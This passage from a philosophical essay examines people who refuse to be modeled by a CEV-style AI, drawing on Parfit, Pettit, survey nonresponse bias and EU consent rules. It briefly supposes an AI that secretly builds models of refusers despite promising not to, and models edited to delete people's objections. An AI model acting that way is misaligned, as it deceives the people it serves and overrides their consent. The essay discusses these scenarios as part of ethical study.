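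White politicians still controlled the budgets, since the South had no Black governors then and very few Black legislators. Some white politicians openly changed sides. George Wallace, who had demanded permanent segregation when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, declared in 1971 that "Alabama belongs to us all." He may have changed his views, but politicians who did not adapt generally lost office. According to Equitable Growth, a related study by Giovanni Facchini, Brian Knight and Cecilia Testa found that the Act reduced arrests of Black people where voters elected the chief law enforcement officer, but not where the officer was appointed. If better attitudes among white people were the only cause, one would expect arrests to have fallen in both kinds of places.

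Goodwill was a poor substitute for votes in all three cases. Extrapolation might have narrowed the gap by informing voters about hygiene or about how poor people lived. It is harder to know whether it would have changed segregationists' minds, since they lived alongside the people they excluded and already knew a good deal about how those people were treated. The groups that benefited from voting were also large enough to swing elections. If only a few thousand people refused to be modeled, counting them would not give the AI much more reason to attend to their needs.

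### Rights on paper

Unlike goodwill, a guarantee does not depend on anyone liking the people it protects. Ruth would get food and medicine even if most of humankind found her religion absurd. But writing a right down does not secure it. The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, but from 1890 southern states got around it with measures that did not mention race, and for about half a century fewer than a tenth of Black southerners were registered. Some states let a man who could not read register if he understood a passage read aloud to him, and a local official decided whether he had understood it.

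An AI could enforce a guarantee far more reliably than Congress enforced the amendment, but someone would still have to decide what the guarantee's words mean. If the AI used humankind's extrapolated volition to decide how much company is "adequate" or when a home is "comfortable," the people in the base could shrink the guarantee without repealing any of it. A refuser would be safer if the AI used meanings fixed in advance, or accepted her own statement of what was adequate, within some limit on cost.

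Fixed meanings go out of date. A guarantee of child health written in 1850 would not have included hygiene campaigns based on the discovery of germs. Women's votes helped because they got governments to act on new knowledge. A guarantee could partly make up for being out of date by tying what refusers get to what other people get. If the people in the base gave themselves a new vaccine, the AI would have to offer it to refusers too. The people in the base would then look after refusers whenever they looked after themselves, at least where their needs were alike, though this would not give Amir the silence he needs.

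### The kind master

Even if the people in the base are kind and treat refusers generously, refusers would still have a serious complaint under a tradition that Pettit (2026) describes in *Domination and Subordination*. The ancient Romans used *dominatio* for a master's relationship to a slave who depended on his will, and they saw this dependence as the opposite of freedom. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit mentions the Roman image of a slave whose master is kind and gentle. The slave may do as he likes all day, but only because his master allows it. Philosophers in this tradition understand freedom as non-domination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as independence from arbitrary power.

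A refuser who relied on goodwill would resemble that slave, except that her master would be the combined will of several billion people. She might be careful not to annoy them. Ruth, for instance, might stop preaching against transfusions if she thought that people who found her tiresome would want less for her.

A guarantee that nobody could revoke would remove that worry for the goods it covers. Ruth would still get her dinner even if everyone found her tiresome. She would also depend on the AI, which might be able to break the guarantee but never want to. Whether this would leave her at the AI's mercy, as she would be with a kind master, depends on whether a mind that will never want to do something is still free to do it. But people who agree to be modeled depend on the AI in the same way, so this dependence does not come from refusing.

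The people who wrote the guarantee pose a greater difficulty. Pettit has argued that laws need not dominate people who share equally in controlling them. But nobody, including the person it protects, controls a guarantee that can never change. If its writers included lifesaving treatment but forgot the right to decline it, their decision would still determine what happens to Ruth's body long after they died, and no one could overrule it.

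The guarantee would be less dominating if each person could change her own version. Ruth could give up her right to emergency blood or accept improvements as medicine advanced, and nobody else could take anything away from her. She would control her own protection without having a vote on anyone else's, and the AI would only have to follow her stated wishes. It would still have to refuse changes that took resources from other people, such as Ines adding a few billion galaxies to her guarantee.

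Anything outside the guarantee would still depend on other people, as Ines's hopes for space would. This is largely true for people who agree to be modeled, too. Ruth's sister would be one person among billions, and if the others wanted something for her that she would hate, her own extrapolated volition would hardly ever be enough to stop them. She would need the guarantee and the veto almost as much as Ruth does, so the people in the base have a selfish reason not to weaken either one.

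## Does refusing to be modeled defeat the refuser's own purposes?

Ruth, Amir and Ines all give something up by refusing, and other people's goodwill replaces only part of it. They may still have been right to refuse, since people often give up a lot for what they care about. Refusing would be a worse mistake if it set back the aim that led them to refuse.

### Costly refusals and self-defeating ones

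In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked when a theory about how to act fails by its own standard. He called a theory directly individually self-defeating if someone who successfully follows it is certain to achieve the aims it gives them less well than if they had not followed it. A theory is directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone in a group successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are certain to be achieved less well than if no one had followed it. A theory can also be indirectly self-defeating, when trying to achieve its aims, or being disposed to, makes them worse achieved.

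Parfit's definitions are about theories, but they can be adapted to a single act such as refusing. A refusal is then self-defeating if it achieves the person's aims in refusing less well than agreeing to be modeled would have. Amir refused because he did not want a machine explaining him to himself. If he then sleeps badly for years because of the hum in his ventilation, he has lost a lot of sleep by refusing, but he has achieved his aim. If he had refused in the hope of a quieter life, the hum would have made his refusal self-defeating.

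A person who makes the second kind of refusal is mistaken about the consequences. Parfit set such mistakes aside. A man who steals because he wrongly expects to get away with it is bad at pursuing his own interests, but his mistake doesn't show that he was wrong to pursue them. The remedy is better information, which the AI could offer to everyone.

Collective self-defeat is harder to fix because it can happen even when nobody is mistaken. For example, two people might each have a choice between taking one unit of some benefit and giving the other person three. Each gets one more unit by taking, whatever the other does. But each ends up with three units if both give and only one if both take.

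### Ines and the conscious copy

Ines refused because a detailed model of her might be conscious. If she wants the AI not to create and delete a mind on her account, refusing achieves that aim, however many minds the AI creates for other reasons. In Parfit's terms, the aim is agent-relative because it concerns her own part in what happens. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five has a similar aim, and refusing does not defeat it even if other people go on killing.

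Ines might instead want as few minds as possible to suffer this fate. Refusing then prevents only the models of her, while her extrapolated volition might have helped to protect others. If it had a one in eight billion chance of deciding whether a trillion artificial minds are mistreated, agreeing would spare 125 of them on average. But the AI might create and discard more than 125 versions of her to find out what she wanted, so even on this view it is unclear whether she should have agreed.

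The AI may also find it hard to leave Ines out, because it is supposed to extrapolate people growing up together. Suppose she has argued with her brother about space for twenty years. To work out what he would think after fifty more, the AI needs something to stand in for her. It could leave her out, which would distort his volition, or put an average sister in her place. If it reconstructed her from his memories, it would be modeling her after all, from worse evidence. Her refusal works only if it covers other people's memories of her as well as her own mind.

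### What a refusal reveals

Refusing in order to protect one's privacy can itself reveal something about the refuser. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet 2011) describes a company installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León. Convicted criminals had to be scanned, and the company expected everyone else to volunteer. One of its executives said that "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you."

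How suspicious a refusal looks depends on who else refuses. Suppose 1 percent of people have something dangerous to hide, and all of them refuse. If 1 percent of everyone else also refuses, about half of all refusers have something dangerous to hide. If 20 percent of everyone else refuses, fewer than 5 percent of refusers do. A person who refuses for privacy therefore attracts less suspicion when many ordinary people refuse too.

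Life under the guarantee can also require people to disclose things. Any nurse who opens Ruth's purse can learn her religion from her card. Amir has to explain to strangers why he wants fewer visitors. An AI with a model of him could have arranged that without anyone else finding out. Refusing may defeat his purpose if he mainly wants to keep other people from knowing about him, but not if he mainly wants to keep the AI from knowing, because he decides what to disclose.

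### Distrusting the AI that keeps the promise

Someone who refuses because she distrusts the AI still depends on it to honor the guarantee and to keep its promise not to model her, and she might never find out if it broke that promise. If she thinks the AI is malicious, refusing gives her almost no protection, because an AI willing to misuse a model of her would presumably also be willing to build one in secret or to stop delivering her food.

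Refusing makes more sense if her distrust is narrower. She may think the AI is honest but bad at predicting people like her, or she may trust the AI but not the people who could later get hold of the model of her, such as the insurer in Diego's case.

The refuser may also prefer promises she can check. She can see whether her dinner has arrived, but not whether the AI has correctly worked out what she would want after fifty more years of growing up. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. Withholding the reasoning may be good for humankind, but it leaves a suspicious person with nothing to inspect. Yudkowsky would not have believed a politician who claimed to follow someone's volition while that person protested.

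### Refusing as a protest

Some people may refuse because they want nobody to be modeled. Before the AI exists, refusing could work, since its builders may need public support. A reputation for stubbornness may even help a protester. Parfit imagined a driver whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The driver promises a stranger a reward for taking him home, but he never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he cannot lie convincingly. The stranger realizes that the driver will not pay once he is home, and leaves him in the desert. Similarly, if the builders know that a protester will give in as soon as refusing becomes inconvenient, they only have to make it inconvenient. She may do better if they know that she would refuse no matter what she lost by it, even though she may sometimes lose more than refusing is worth.

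After the AI is running, the same protest may backfire. Yudkowsky expected CEV to shut itself down if humankind objected to being predicted, but CEV does not count people who refuse to be modeled. If the 15.2 percent of people who opposed AI predictors in the hospital survey refused and everyone else agreed, the AI would begin with a population in which nobody objected to modeling. Some participants might come to object once the AI had extrapolated them, but the original objectors could still do most to bring about a shutdown by accepting the modeling they object to.

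### Protecting a faith from being reasoned away

Refusing keeps the AI from extrapolating Ruth's faith away, even if the guarantee still gives her blood.

Ruth's congregation also needs room in the shared future for its way of life, and the people whom the AI counts will decide how much room there is. Her refusal could help or harm the congregation, depending on what its members would support after extrapolation. Suppose 20 percent of the people counted would, once extrapolated, support leaving room for such congregations. If more than 20 percent of Ruth's fellow members would do so, they would raise that percentage by taking part. If fewer would, they would lower it.

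Many former believers keep some affection for their old religion, though some become fierce critics of it. I expect that even members who lost their faith would be kinder to the congregation than strangers are. Refusing therefore probably harms the congregation, although it protects Ruth's own faith from the AI.

### When the people who share a value refuse together

A single refusal hardly changes what the AI finds, but a value can nearly vanish if the people who hold it tend to refuse. Survey researchers have a formula for this, because people who do not answer a survey often differ from those who do. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, give it in a form that also fits refusals:

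bias = refusal rate × (average among participants − average among refusers)

In one example, survey participants spend an average of $201 on clothing and nonparticipants spend $501. The survey's average is $120 too low if 40 percent of people do not take part, and $15 too low if 5 percent do not.

Now let 10 percent of people want most of space left wild, and let 60 percent of them refuse to be modeled, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, 100 hold the value, of whom 60 refuse and 40 take part. Of the other 900, 45 refuse and 855 take part. The AI counts 895 people, and the 40 who hold the value make up about 4.5 percent of them. Among the 105 refusers, about 57 percent hold it. The formula gives the same result:

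0.105 × (4.5% − 57.1%) ≈ −5.5 percentage points

Only about a tenth of the population has refused, but the value has lost more than half of its share because the two groups refuse at different rates. If 60 percent of each group refused, the value would keep its 10 percent share.

| Refusal among people who hold the value | Refusal among everyone else | The value's share of those counted |
|---|---|---|
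| 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 5% | 7.6% |
| 60% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |

Surveys can miss the people who matter most to the question being studied. The US National Academies cite a national health survey that used eye photographs to study diabetes. People who skipped the photographs were 59 percent more likely to report fair or poor health than those who took part in the main survey.

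Under CEV, a minority whose share shrank could lose its power to block something. If, as in Yudkowsky's example, a strong 10 percent exactly balanced a weak 60 percent, each member of the minority would count as much as six opponents. After the refusals in the example, the minority could balance only about 27 percent of those counted, but its opponents would make up about 64 percent.

Refusing can be collectively self-defeating in Parfit's sense. Suppose that 800 million people, ten percent of humankind, each gain one unit of privacy by refusing. Suppose also that each refusal makes a wild universe less likely, so that every one of them loses a hundred-millionth of a unit. Each person gains by refusing, whatever the others do. But if all of them refuse, each gains one unit and loses eight.

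Parfit showed that a theory cannot directly defeat itself in this way if it gives everyone the same aims. If these people cared only about wild space, none of them would have a reason to refuse. Their refusals defeat their shared aim because each person also has a private one. They could avoid this by agreeing to take part together, or by asking those who mind least to volunteer.

### Can sympathetic participants make up the difference?

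The AI could give extra weight to the participants who hold the value, as survey researchers do when they know that a group is underrepresented. In the example, each of the 40 participants who hold the value would count 2.5 times and each of the others about 1.05 times, which would bring the value back to 10 percent. The AI would have to know the value's true share, but it could learn that from an anonymous ballot without modeling any refuser.

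Weighting works well only if the participants resemble the refusers they represent, and here they may not, because the people who care most about wild space may also be the most opposed to being modeled. If refusers hold the value at strength 10 and participants at strength 4, its total strength among the original 1,000 people is 760. The AI counts 160 without weights and 400 with them. Weighting therefore corrects the number of supporters but captures only about half of the value's total strength.

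Another technique, imputation, fills in a record for each missing person, using patterns among the people who answered. An AI that did this for Ines would be making a rough individual model of her, so a promise to respect her refusal should rule it out.

People who do not hold the value could also support it out of sympathy. To restore its share, about 50 of the 855 other participants, or 6 percent, would have to take it up as strongly as the people who already hold it. That would leave them less influence for their own causes. Arbital considers it fair to expect this of people who want to protect animals, but refusers could hardly count on it. Sympathizers might also prefer a milder version of the cause, such as a few protected galaxies. A veto over what others do to refusers would not help, because it protects the refusers themselves and not their missing values.

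### Would she agree if she thought about it longer?

The AI would have to model Ruth to find out whether she would agree to be modeled if she knew more, so it could not rely on that agreement to justify modeling her against her will. This is like searching a house to see whether the owner has left a note that permits searches. If the model of Ruth still refused after long reflection, the AI would have wronged her by its own standard. Deleting the model would not undo the wrong, and in Ines's case the deletion would be part of it.

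Yudkowsky's shutdown has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it would come only after the AI had predicted the people who object. But he recognized that the order of the questions matters. In his plan, the AI asks whether Fred wants a particular desire included in his volition before it asks what that volition wants. He also pointed out that one cannot define a quality by asking how people would define it if they had more of it. The process has to start somewhere else, and for consent the natural place is what the person says now.

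Other starting points are easy to abuse. In Arbital's plan for letting an AI project's contributors check everyone's extrapolated volition, the AI deletes any worry about the check from its models of people, so that the check doesn't influence what they want. A designer could likewise delete Ruth's worry about being modeled, and the resulting version of her would probably consent.

The AI could give Ruth some evidence without modeling her, for instance that nine in ten people who first refused and later agreed were glad they agreed. She should treat that figure with caution, because it leaves out everyone who never agreed, and they may be more like her. She could also do the reflecting herself, over as many years as she likes, and the AI could ask her again.

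### Terms that do not punish refusal

A person's consent to be modeled means little if refusing would leave her badly off. Under recital 42 of the European Union's *GDPR Recitals* (2016), which explain its data protection regulation, consent is not free if a person is "unable to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment." If refusers lived in crowded dormitories while everyone else lived in comfort, many people would agree to be modeled in order to get out. But if refusers were as well off as everyone else in every respect, nobody would need to be modeled for their own sake, and the AI would have much less reason to model anyone.

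European regulators have faced a similar problem, with much lower stakes, in advertising. In November 2023, Meta gave users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between full tracking and a monthly fee. *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024), from the board that coordinates the EU's data protection authorities (EDPB), concludes that large platforms usually cannot obtain valid consent by offering only those two options. A platform can offer an "equivalent alternative," which may differ from the tracked version only as much as the missing data makes necessary.

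The European Commission reports in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) that Meta agreed to offer a version with less personalized ads from January 2026, after the Commission found that it had breached a separate law on digital markets. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, objects in *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) that this version interrupts people with ad breaks. Having less data about someone may make the ads less relevant to her, but it does not require Meta to interrupt her.

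The same test separates a refuser's unavoidable losses from penalties. If Amir sleeps badly because the AI does not know that the hum disturbs him, his loss is unavoidable because it results from the missing knowledge. If the AI gives him a smaller apartment than his neighbors, it is penalizing him. Ines cannot have an extrapolated vote without being modeled, but the AI could count the wishes she states, and it could give her an equal share of the stars without knowing anything about her mind. By this test, much of what she stands to lose would be a penalty.

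Models would still be useful without the penalties. Some people would still want one because it made their lives suit them better. The AI could also use models of a few thousand volunteers to improve the defaults for everyone. But the volunteers would be taking a risk for other people's benefit, and if everyone left volunteering to others, the defaults would not improve. The AI could give volunteers something extra, though refusers might reasonably call that a penalty for refusing.

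Other people can penalize refusers even if the AI does not. Peppet explains how with a standard example from economics. A crate holds up to 100 oranges, and the buyer cannot open it before paying. The seller may stay silent about the number but may not lie. A seller with 100 oranges will say so to get the full price. The buyer will then assume that a silent seller has 99 or fewer, so a seller with 99 speaks up too, and so on down to the seller with one. Peppet fears privacy could unravel in the same way. Drivers who let an insurer monitor their cars could already earn discounts of up to 25 percent, and he expected refusing a monitor might one day look like an admission of bad driving. If an AI issued certificates predicting how reliable people would be as tenants or spouses, landlords and suitors might assume the worst about anyone without one.

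Unraveling sometimes stops partway. When some American colleges stopped requiring scores from the SAT admissions test, Black applicants and women were more likely than others to withhold theirs, even when the scores were reasonably good. Researchers suggested that these applicants may have believed the test was unfair. If people know that many refusers have religious or moral reasons, they will likewise infer less from a refusal.

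Peppet doubts that forbidding questions helps much, because people with good answers volunteer them, and a law against volunteering them would restrict free speech. The AI's case looks easier, because the AI could simply never issue such certificates, and then nobody would have one to show.

### Changing one's mind later

If Ruth refuses to be modeled at 40, she can still agree at 70. Undoing an agreement is harder. BEUC notes that under EU law, consent must be as easy to withdraw as it was to give. Ruth could have her model deleted, but the AI would already have acted on what it learned from it, and if the model was conscious, deleting it would be what Ines feared. People who are unsure therefore have some reason to refuse first and perhaps agree later, if the choice affects only their own lives.

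Agreeing later does not undo every loss from waiting. If Amir agrees after ten years, he may get a quieter apartment, but he will still have slept badly for those ten years. If Ruth develops dementia before she agrees, the AI can no longer learn from her what she would have wanted. She could guard against this by leaving a sealed record of herself that the AI may open only with her permission, or with her sister's if Ruth can no longer give it. But someone who refused to protect their privacy might not want such a record to exist.

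Ines has the most to lose by waiting, because other people will make decisions about space in the meantime. If they settle half of the remaining open questions every decade, only an eighth will be left for her to have a say in when she joins after thirty years. She also cannot expect people to leave a galaxy where they have already built cities.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where humankind's future choices were unpredictable. He also expected direct voting to replace extrapolation once people were wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. If the AI put off every irreversible decision until then, Ines could vote on them without ever having been modeled. But space would stay empty in the meantime. Ines wants that anyway, so the people who hoped to live there might not see the delay as neutral.
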